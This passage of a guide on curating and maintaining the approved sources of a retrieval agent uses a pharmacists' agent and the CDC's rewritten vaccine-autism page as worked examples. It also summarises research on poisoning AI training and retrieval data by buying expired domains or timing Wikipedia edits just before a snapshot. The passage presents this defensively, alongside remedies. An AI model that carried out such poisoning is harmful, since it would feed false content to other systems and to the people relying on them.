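E-book files don't wear out, so Larson considers "ugly" irrelevant to them, but converting a scanned page into text can damage its content.

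### Ten sources under review

The next table applies the tests to ten invented sources from the pharmacists' agent, reviewed in December 2026.

| Source | Published | Retrievals in a year | What the reviewer found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's notice about an antidote | 2011 | 0 | Still in force, and nothing else covers it | Keep |
| Textbook chapter on doses in kidney disease | 2018 | 4 | Still correct, but the search usually misses it | Keep, and repair the search |
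| News section of a pharmacy site | Daily | 900 | Reliable on shortages, but printed a wrong dose | Restrict to shortages |
| Drug maker's page about its own product | 2025 | 240 | Correct on ingredients, vague on side effects | Restrict to ingredients and packaging |
| National prescribing handbook, 2024 edition | 2024 | 3,100 | The 2026 edition is out | Replace, and use the old edition only for questions about its period |
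| Scanned table of children's doses | 2019 | 410 | Conversion turned 0.5 mg into 5 mg | Replace with the publisher's digital copy |
| Health site that rewords official leaflets | 2023 | 1,700 | The corpus already has the leaflets | Remove |
| Trial of a painkiller | 2020 | 35 | The journal retracted it over invented data | Remove, but keep the retraction notice |
| Veterinary dosing guide | 2022 | 60 | Outside the scope; somebody admitted it by mistake | Remove |
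| Manual for discontinued pharmacy software | 2016 | 2 | No pharmacy still uses the software | Remove |

CREW's five-year limit for medicine would flag five of the ten sources for review: the antidote notice, the kidney chapter, the scanned table, the trial and the software manual. Reviewing these is reasonable, but deleting them all would be a mistake because two should stay. A rule that deleted anything with fewer than ten retrievals would be worse, because it would remove the notice, the chapter and the manual but keep the retracted trial and the wrong doses.

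Restricting a source is often better than removing it. For example, a site's news section may be the only place where pharmacists can learn of a shortage the same day. If the site has published one wrong dose, that error does no harm as long as the agent can't use the site for doses. Libraries have no close equivalent, because they can't control which parts of a book a borrower reads.

### Deleting a source everywhere

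Removing an e-book takes two steps, according to Larson: deciding about its content, and getting it out of the collection. The second may involve the library's catalogue, a server, and a vendor who sold the book as part of a bundle. A document in an agent's corpus can survive in more places than that:

- the stored file and its backups
- the chunks made from it, in both the keyword index and the index of embeddings
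- saved search results and saved answers, which some systems reuse to cut costs
- summaries and notes that the agent wrote from it
- the list of allowed sites in each tool that can reach the web

A long manual is split into hundreds of chunks, and a single one left behind after deletion can still supply a wrong dose. The operator can avoid this by numbering each document when adding it and attaching that number to everything the system makes from it. To delete the document, the operator then removes every item with that number. Some databases only hide deleted records until a later clean-up, and restoring a backup can bring a document back, so the operator should keep a permanent list of removed numbers and delete any matching items after every restoration.

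To check that a document has been removed, someone searches for an unusual sentence from it, then asks the agent a question that only this document could answer. They should ask it in a new conversation, because an open one may still contain the text. If a developer has also trained the model on the document, deleting the file won't remove what the model learned from it.

A team should block a dangerous source before doing anything else. In the example, the team would block the table of children's doses within minutes of finding the error, then use the log to look up the 410 times the agent had retrieved it and warn anyone who might have received a wrong dose. The team can hide a harmless source, such as the software manual, for a month before deleting it, in case somebody still needs it.

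### A record of why each source went

Larson's manual includes a slip to put in each book that leaves the shelf, showing whether staff should sell it, donate it, mend it or throw it away. An operator also needs to know why a source was removed. The record below is for the site that rewords leaflets.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Number 112, whole site |
| What prompted the review | Monthly list of near-duplicates |
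| Fault | Available elsewhere in the corpus |
| Evidence | 47 of 50 sampled pages reword an approved leaflet; the other three are advertisements |
| Similar sources | Two other sites with the same fault, both removed |
| Replacement | The official leaflets |
| Proposed by, decided by | Two names |
| Deleted from | File store, both indexes, saved answers; checked December 4, 2026 |
| Objections | None so far |

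Without the record, another selector might find the same site next year and admit it again. If the licence allows, the team should also keep a copy of the removed text where the agent can't reach it, so someone can later check whether the decision was right. The fields for what prompted the review and for similar sources matter because this kind of information was the most revealing evidence in a court case about weeding.

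### Does weeding improve a collection?

Libraries have used CREW for half a century, but there is little evidence that it works. Greiner (2012), in *Weeding, Part 1*, complained that he knew of no study of whether CREW produces a better collection: "It ‘sounds right’, but we don’t know if it is right." Greiner also objected that CREW follows someone else's idea of a collection instead of what a library's own readers want, and suspected that ugly books bother librarians more than readers. A reader who had run a mid-sized branch replied that CREW worked well there because the branch needed only popular books and larger libraries nearby had the rest.

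Greiner suggested that a library list 100 ugly books, replace 50 with new copies, and compare loans of the two groups after a year or two. He thought this experiment probably wouldn't happen.

Larson argues that weeding can increase loans, and reports that patrons in many libraries assumed the shelves were full of new purchases when staff had only removed old books. The manual gives no loan figures. Even a measured rise would be hard to attribute to weeding, because libraries often buy replacements at the same time. A convincing study would have to compare weeded sections with similar sections left alone.

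The manual cites one number, from a three-year Yale study in which readers asked for only 3.5% of the weeded items within two years. This suggests that weeding seldom disappoints readers, though they may not ask for a book that the catalogue no longer lists. It doesn't show that the remaining collection served them better. The figure is less reassuring for an agent, which can't borrow missing documents as a library can. If an operator removed 200 documents and users later needed 3.5% of them, seven would be missing.

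Experiments on AI systems have produced mixed results on collection size. The long COVID system did better with four documents than with 110, but AVA declined far fewer questions after the World Bank enlarged its collection. Neither comparison involved removing sources from an existing collection.

An operator can run a version of Greiner's experiment much faster than a library can. The operator hides the candidates for removal, reruns the test questions and has people compare the answers without knowing which is which. Suppose that 12 of 200 answers change, nine for the better and three for the worse. If hiding the sources made no difference to quality, a result at least that favourable would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. Someone should read the three worse answers before deleting anything, because one wrong dose could outweigh all nine improvements.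 The test must also include questions about rare emergencies, or it will miss the value of sources needed only then, as the retrieval log does.

### When weeding hides censorship

The most serious objection to selecting sources is that it can amount to censorship. Asheim answered in 1953 that a selector looks for reasons to keep a book, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. Asheim's *Selection and Censorship: A Reappraisal*, written thirty years later, still defends this distinction and describes the librarian's responsibility as defending access to ideas.

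The distinction between selection and censorship depends on motive, which outsiders can't see. A selector and a censor can both give "irrelevant" as the reason for removing a book. This is roughly what happened in Llano County, Texas, which has about 21,000 people and three library branches.

In 2021, after residents complained about books in Llano County's libraries, the library director, Amber Milum, removed 17 titles. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the removed books included seven comic children's books about bottoms and farting, a sex education book, Maurice Sendak's *In the Night Kitchen*, two histories of American racism, and books about gay and transgender teenagers. Seven library users sued. The county argued that Milum had weeded the books in the ordinary way, using CREW and MUSTIE.

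The trial judge, Robert Pitman, didn't believe it, and in March 2023 he ordered the county to put the books back within 24 hours while the case continued. Everyone seemed to agree that reasonable people could differ over how to apply MUSTIE, so Pitman looked at how the books had come up for review. Milum had testified that she reviewed eight of the 17 because they were on a resident's list of objectionable titles, and complaints had also prompted the reviews of the other nine. There was no evidence that anyone had planned to review them before the complaints, and many other books with the same faults had apparently stayed on the shelves for years.

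Head librarian Tina Castelan testified that 11 of the removals broke the county's weeding policy. Milum had called *In the Night Kitchen* old and worn, but there was no record of damage. Castelan would have replaced a worn copy because the book is a classic. She accepted that two other removals followed the policy. One was *Being Jazz*, a transgender teenager's memoir that nobody had borrowed since 2017. Castelan would still have kept it because the library had only one or two books on the subject.

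The county appealed. Three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reduced the order to eight books in 2024. In May 2025 the full court threw it out by ten votes to seven. The ten judges held that library users can't challenge a removal by claiming a right to receive information. Seven of those ten also held that a public library's choice of books is the government's own speech, which the constitutional guarantee of free speech doesn't restrict.

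The plaintiffs had described weeding as neutral maintenance, but the majority cited the CREW manual, which tells librarians to remove material with "biased, racist, or sexist terminology or views". The court called such advice "unmistakably viewpoint discrimination". On this narrow point the majority was right, because nobody can apply "misleading" or "trivial" without judging what a book says. Jensen objects that the court treated the manual as official policy when librarians are free to ignore it. That is true, but it doesn't make the manual's criteria neutral.

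However, the court accepted that county officials ordered the books removed in response to public complaints, and it didn't find that the county had simply been weeding. The county won because the law gave the library's users no claim, whatever the county's motive.

SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County* (2025) records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 8, 2025, which leaves the ruling in force in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Publishers Weekly's *Supreme Court Denies Petition to Hear Little v. Llano County* (2025) quotes the lead plaintiff, Leila Green Little, as saying that "we now live in a censorship state". The American Library Association's *Supreme Court refuses to hear Little v. Llano County* (2025) says the decision will significantly restrict the freedom to read in the three states. But a refusal to hear a case doesn't endorse the ruling, and the wider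 question is still open. School Library Journal's *Supreme Court Will Not Hear Little v. Llano County* reports that even the county's lawyer had urged the Supreme Court to wait until other appeals courts had ruled on library removals.

The free speech guarantee binds governments, so it wouldn't restrict a private company's allowlist. But anyone who suspects that an operator is hiding a motive can usefully ask, as the trial judge did, why this source came up for review and what happened to other sources with the same fault.

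With good records, an outsider can answer the second question by counting. Suppose a city runs an agent for residents, and 40 of its sources haven't changed in five years. Half of them often criticise the city council. The city has removed 12 of these 20 critical sources and only four of the other 20. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The city should have to explain the gap, though the explanation might be innocent.

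An operator can also suppress a source without deleting it. During the lawsuit, Llano County's lawyer anonymously gave the library copies of the 17 books. Staff kept them behind the counter and out of the catalogue, and lent them to anyone who knew to ask. Pitman ruled that this wasn't real access. In much the same way, a source can stay on an agent's list but have a ranking weight so low that the model never receives it, so operators need to record reductions in weight too.

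### The special problem of a public body

Einarsson and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own work on the Icelandic service. They write that deciding which sources are trustworthy "shades into editorial control", and they are wary of letting a public body restrict what its AI system may read. Their service is editorially independent but receives state money, and the government had proposed the referendum. Excluding the anti-EU broadcaster that reviewers often flagged might make the answers more accurate, but the broadcaster's audience could see it as the state silencing one side.

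The paper mentions a lighter alternative, which is to let users choose the domains a search may draw on. This takes some power away from the institution, but it also asks users to judge the sources, and according to the paper, readers have never been reliable at judging what they find online. Someone who trusts only one side's websites would get an agent that agrees with them. The idea is even worse for drug doses, because the operator can't hand responsibility for a dangerous source to the patient. A reasonable compromise is to let users narrow the approved list but not add to it.

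### What an operator can do about it

No procedure can prove that a selector's motives are pure. Several can make a bad motive harder to hide.

The operator should publish its criteria, its list of sources, and its reasons for refusals and removals, so that people can check whether it applies the criteria evenly. Publishing the criteria alone is a weak safeguard, since CREW and the MUSTIE faults that the county relied on were already public. An attacker could use the list to choose a site to break into, but the added risk is probably small because an attacker can already learn most of the list by asking the agent questions and reading its citations.

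A selector has to judge balance across the whole collection, as Castelan did with *Being Jazz*, because a source that looks dispensable on its own may be the last one to represent a serious position. But a selector doesn't have to find a source for every claim. The Fifth Circuit's majority invited doubters to ask a librarian for the "Holocaust Denial Section", and an agent for pharmacists likewise doesn't need a site claiming that vaccines contain microchips. Balance is needed where informed people disagree, as two national institutes do about talking therapy for ME/CFS. Even a balanced corpus can produce one-sided answers, since only a few passages reach the model, so somebody has to read the answers as well.

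Naming the people who decide makes them answerable, but they also need the freedom to refuse. Milum removed eight of the Llano books within a week of receiving a resident's list, without having read any of them. She worked for the county officials who wanted them removed. Axios' *This is only the beginning* (2025) reports that Suzette Baker, head librarian at one branch, alleged that the county fired her for refusing to remove books. An operator can give its selectors some protection by requiring requests from a chief executive or a minister to go through the same form and appear in the same public record as anyone else's.

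That form starts a reconsideration procedure, which lets anyone ask the operator to remove, restrict or restore a source. The deadlines below are suggestions for a small team.

| Step | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Block the source if the alleged error could injure someone | Pharmacist on duty | Same day |
| Confirm receipt and enter the request in the public record | Whoever runs the form | 2 working days |
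| Read the source, ask its publisher to comment, and check how the team treated similar sources | Selector for the subject | 15 working days |
| Send a decision that names the criterion and the evidence | Same selector | 20 working days |
| Hear an appeal | Someone who took no part in the decision | 20 working days after the appeal |

A challenged source should stay in use until the selector decides, unless it could injure someone. Otherwise a complaint would be enough to remove it, at least for a month, and determined people would keep complaining. In Llano County, two residents repeatedly borrowed the children's books they disliked so that nobody else could read them. The operator can also decline to review the same source twice in a year unless the second request contains new evidence.

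Suppose the pharmacy site's publisher objects to the restriction. The publisher shows that it has corrected the wrong dose and that a second pharmacist now checks every figure before publication. The selector samples recent articles and finds no errors, but the prescribing handbook already covers doses, so admitting the site for them would add a risk and very little coverage. The restriction stays, but the record should replace the original reason with this one, because the publisher has fixed the fault and other operators may read the entry.

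Publishers can find out from the list that an agent no longer uses them, but ordinary users rarely learn that a source has been removed, because an answer shows them only the sources that remain. When the agent replies that its sources don't cover a question, it should link to the list, the record of removals and the form.

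## Checking sources that change after approval

A publisher can change an approved source while the source's entry on the operator's list stays the same. The table separates five kinds of change, because each leaves different traces and needs a different response.

| Change | What stays the same | How to notice | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited content | Address and owner | Compare the page with a saved copy | Use the saved copy until a person has read the new text |
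| New ownership | Address, name and usually the old articles | Company registers, the site's legal notice, news reports | Check the owner and funding, then score the source again |
| Lapsed domain | Only the address | A registration date later than the approval | Block the address at once |
| Changed editorial policy | Address, owner and name | New editors, reviewers or contributors | Read a sample of recent pages |
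| Disappearance | Sometimes the address, with an error message | Requests that keep failing for several days | Look for a new address, and note on any saved copy that the original has gone |

A lapsed domain is the most urgent change to catch, because the address is still approved when someone else registers it. A missing page is the easiest change to misinterpret, and an operator shouldn't assume that its advice has been withdrawn. The Texas State Library, for example, took down its CREW manual without calling any of the advice wrong.

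### What $60 could buy in 2023

Developers often train image models on datasets that contain only image addresses and captions. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images, sometimes from a list that is years old. An allowlist of domains has the same weakness, since a site can change between the operator's check and the agent's visit.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) searched ten of these datasets for expired domains. Anyone could register such a domain and put new images at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains held 0.7% of the images in LAION-400M, from 2021, and 6.5% of those in PubFig, from 2010.

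The researchers bought six domains per dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have tampered with. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In one dataset they checked, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

They also studied Wikipedia, where volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Many datasets use complete copies of the encyclopedia. Wikipedia made these copies twice a month, working through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could estimate, usually to within about half an hour, when the copying would reach an article, and edit it just beforehand. The false text would stay in that copy even after a volunteer removed it from the site.

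*PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, cites a figure of 6.5% from Carlini and colleagues. This is the share of English Wikipedia articles for which an attacker could have got a false edit into a copy of the site, not the share at risk on the live site. Carlini and colleagues expected a real attacker to reach a smaller share because of bans and limits on editing. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to attack than the English one.

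One proposed remedy is for Wikipedia to hold each new copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. A one-day delay would catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. An operator who saves pages for an agent can also wait a day before using a new version of a page that the public can edit, then check whether the edit has survived.

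To guard against expired domains, the list's maintainer can publish a hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file does. The user discards any download whose hash doesn't match the published one. Six of the datasets adopted hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers, but three others released after the paper's first version did not. Real attackers, including journal hijackers, have used expired domains elsewhere, but nobody seems to have counted how often an agent's approved sources change hands.

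### How quickly sources change

Carlini and colleagues still had the original files of a dataset from 2018, so they could measure how much had changed. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. About 12% had therefore vanished in five years and another 55% had changed. If *r* is a steady yearly rate of change or loss, then

e^(−5*r*) = 1.1/3.3, which gives *r* ≈ 0.22.

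This figure is a rough guide for an operator with no records of its own. Many of the changes were probably harmless, such as a site resizing its pictures, and articles may change at a different rate from images. Sources also vary, from a page about medicine shortages that can change every day to an old court decision that may never change. After a year or two, an operator can replace the figure with its own. An operator that checked 60 sources for two years and found 12 changes that mattered would have a rate of 12/120, or 0.1 changes per source per year.

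### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

A harder case is a respected site whose rightful owner changes it for the worse. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, has a web page about vaccines and autism. A copy saved on August 7, 2025, titled *Autism and Vaccines*, begins with the statement that studies "have shown that there is no link" between the two. An older version in a university library's web archive, *Vaccines Do Not Cause Autism*, reports that no links have been found between any vaccine ingredient and autism.

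On November 19, 2025, the CDC replaced its page on autism and vaccines. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* quotes the new text, which says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a longtime opponent of vaccines. According to news reports that FactCheck.org cites, the CDC's career staff took no part in the change and didn't know about it.

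The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk. In a footnote, it said it had kept the heading because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor whose vote Kennedy had needed to become secretary. Software that searched the page for that sentence would have found it before and after the rewrite.

A department spokesman called the new page a "common-sense update". The page's argument depends on the fact that no study of this kind can rule out every possible link. The same reasoning would cast doubt on the safety of almost anything. The page's best point is that researchers haven't tested every infant vaccine separately, but they have tested the suggested causes, including the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, a mercury-based preservative, aluminium, and the number of vaccines a child receives. The aluminium study covered more than 1.2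 million Danish children and found no association with autism. The new page selectively cites figures from the study's supplement that appeared to point the other way.

Medical and autism organisations rejected the rewrite within days. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries that found no link between vaccines and autism. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) called the new claim false. Sean O'Leary, who chairs the Academy's infectious disease committee, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he didn't know whether people could still trust what came from the CDC.

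The CDC changed the page again in July 2026, but only the footnote. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the CDC replaced the reference to Cassidy's agreement with a sentence saying that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy called this progress but said the rest of the page was still wrong. In August, CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

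The July version also cited a 2010 study linking the hepatitis B vaccine to autism in boys, which its publisher had retracted in May, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. A page can therefore become less reliable without changing, and software that monitors only the page won't detect this. An operator can also extract the references from the most important pages and check them for retractions.

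### Did AI answers change?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI answers before and after the rewrite, so we don't know whether it changed them. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* quotes GPT-4, an earlier model, as answering that no credible scientific evidence supports a link. A model that has learned this may keep to it, or it may defer to an official page in its context. GPT-5.5 usually deferred, probably under instructions, in Ahmed and colleagues' test of outdated medical documents. An agent that also retrieves the paediatricians' statement is more likely to notice the conflict.

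An operator can test its own agent by asking the question 20 times with the old page in the context and 20 times with the new one. A third set of runs should include both the new page and an independent medical source, which is closer to what a search returns.

The answers matter because many people use AI chatbots for health information. A third of Americans told KFF, a health policy research organisation, that they had done so in the past year. The wording may also affect what parents do. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes a study in *Science* which found that the CDC's revised message could discourage people from vaccinating.

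OpenAI's web search guide still includes `www.cdc.gov` in its sample allowlist, and one of its sample prompts gives the CDC as an example of a reliable source. Neither example concerns vaccines, but a developer who copies the allowlist into a general medical agent also lets the agent retrieve the rewritten page.

### When the institution was the reason for approval

An operator who approved the CDC because of its standing was relying on the agency's own scientists to assess the evidence behind its pages. The rewritten page still has the CDC's name and domain, but it apparently wasn't produced that way.

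A reversal alone isn't a reason to suspend a source. Operators are rarely experts, and one who rejected every official reversal would preserve old mistakes. An agent should have followed NICE's reversal on ME/CFS, for example. This is a good argument for following the CDC too, but the operator should also look at how the reversal came about. NICE released a draft early, which gave outsiders time to object. The CDC changed its page without involving its own scientists, the page misused the studies it cited, and independent specialists rejected it immediately.

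A suitable response is to stop using the page as evidence about vaccines but keep it as evidence of the CDC's position. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the agent should answer no, based on other medical sources. If the parent asks why the CDC's website suggests otherwise, the agent needs the current page, the earlier text and the date of the change.

Whether to drop the rest of the domain is less clear. In CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, several doctors and public health advocates said the agency as a whole could no longer be trusted. Some researchers expect more unreliable statements, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. But one bad page doesn't make the agency's advice on food poisoning wrong, and the CDC may be the only source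 for some national statistics. The operator could suspend all the CDC's vaccine pages, read a sample of its pages on other subjects, and extend the suspension if the sample has similar problems. OpenAI's filter takes whole domains, so in practice the operator could use a separate list without the CDC for questions about vaccines.

Suspending a government source can look like political censorship, so the operator needs a rule it would apply to any agency and to changes in either direction. For example, the rule could allow suspension when an agency reverses its advice without involving its own scientists and independent specialist bodies reject the new evidence, but not merely because the operator disagrees with the health secretary. History of Vaccines' *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* is a good example of openness. Its editors put a note at the top explaining that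 they were updating the article's sources because of the CDC's change.

### A domain, a saved copy or a live page

An operator can approve a whole domain, save a copy of each approved page, or approve individual live pages and have software report any change.

| | Domain | Saved copy | Live page with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person has checked | A sample of the site | The exact text the agent reads | The text on the day of approval |
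| An attacker alters a page | The agent reads the false text | No effect | The agent reads it until someone acts on the alert |
| The publisher corrects an error | The agent gets the correction | The error stays until someone replaces the copy | The agent gets the correction |
| The page disappears | The agent loses it | The agent keeps it | The agent loses it, and the operator finds out |
| The publisher adds a page | The agent can use it unread | Someone has to add it | Someone has to add it |
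| Work | Least | Most, including permission to copy | In between, depending on false alarms |

Saving a page's text protects an agent from later edits, but the saved text can go out of date. An agent reading the August 2025 copy of the CDC's page would have been unaffected by the rewrite. However, that copy describes the 2019 measles count as the highest since the country eliminated the disease in 2000, which stops being true once a later year has a higher count.

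The two methods work well together. The agent reads the saved copy while software compares it with the live page every day. When they differ, a person reviews the difference and either replaces the copy or keeps it and records why. For drug doses, protection from unreviewed changes usually justifies the delay. If a difference might be an urgent safety correction, the agent should stop using the copy until a person has reviewed it. For medicine shortages, the agent should read the live page because yesterday's version may be useless.

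Software should first strip out a page's menus and advertisements, then compare the remaining text exactly with the approved version. A hash of the whole page would raise an alarm whenever an advertisement changed. A looser comparison that ignores small differences is worse, because it could miss a change from 0.5 mg to 5 mg, which removes only two characters. Carlini and colleagues reject loose matching of images for a similar reason, since an attacker can design a change that it overlooks. The software can put changes to numbers, units and words such as "not" at the top of the reviewer's queue.

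### How often to check

Alerts miss some changes, including new owners and retracted references, so a person still has to review each source from time to time. More frequent reviews take more staff time but catch bad changes sooner, and a simple formula balances the two.

Let *c* be the cost of one review in hours, *T* the time between reviews in years, and *r* the number of harmful changes per source per year. Let *h* be the harm that an unnoticed change does per year, which the operator has to express in hours of equivalent work. Reviews cost *c*/*T* hours a year. A change can happen at any point between two reviews, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, *T*/2, and does *hT*/2 of harm. With *r* changes a year, the total yearly cost is about

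*c*/*T* + *rhT*/2.

Setting the slope of this to zero gives −*c*/*T*² + *rh*/2 = 0, so the cost is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*)).

Suppose a review takes half an hour, a source changes harmfully once every five years (*r* = 0.2), and an unnoticed change does 40 hours of harm a year. Then *T* = √(1/8) ≈ 0.35 years, or 4.2 months. The next table compares this interval with others.

| Interval | Review, hours a year | Expected harm, hours a year | Total |
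|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.0 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 4.2 months | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Any checking interval between three and six months works about equally well, so the operator doesn't need precise estimates. The interval is inversely proportional to the square root of *r*, so an estimate of *r* that is four times too high only halves the interval.

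The harm rate, *h*, is the largest reason that checking intervals differ between sources. Raising *h* a hundredfold, to 4,000 hours a year for a page of drug doses, shortens the interval tenfold, to 13 days. Few teams could read every dosing page that often, which is a good reason to give the agent saved copies of those pages.

Alerts allow a longer interval between reviews. If they catch nine harmful changes in ten almost at once, reviews only need to catch the rest, so *r* falls to 0.02 and *T* rises to about 13 months. The yearly total falls from 2.8 hours to 0.9, excluding the time people spend on alerts. If each alert takes five minutes to handle, alerts are worth having on a page that produces fewer than about 23 a year. For a news section that changes every day, reading a regular sample makes more sense.

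The formula assumes that a reviewer always recognises a harmful change, that changes are independent, and that harm builds up steadily. The last assumption is wrong for information about poison antidotes, because one wrong answer on the first day could kill someone. The formula also spreads the risk evenly over the year, although there are warning signs before some changes.

### When to check early

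The operator should review a source before its date if any of these things happens:

- The domain's registration changes, or the address starts redirecting somewhere new.
- The publisher merges, goes bankrupt or gets a new owner.
- The people who choose or review the content leave, as when consultants replaced MEDLINE's selection committee.
- A journal retracts a study that the page relies on.
- Specialist bodies publicly object to the page.
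- A court suspends official advice. In one American case that KFF describes, a judge halted recent changes to federal vaccine policy and suspended the appointments of 13 members of the committee that recommends vaccines.
- Two approved sources that used to agree begin to contradict each other.
- A user or reviewer reports a dangerous answer.

A team can't follow the news about hundreds of publishers, so it should pick the few whose failure would do the most harm and assign a person to follow each. Someone following the CDC would have had months of warning. Before the Senate confirmed Kennedy, Cassidy obtained a promise that the CDC's statements about vaccines and autism would stay on its website. Anyone who read about that promise had good reason to save a copy of the page that day.
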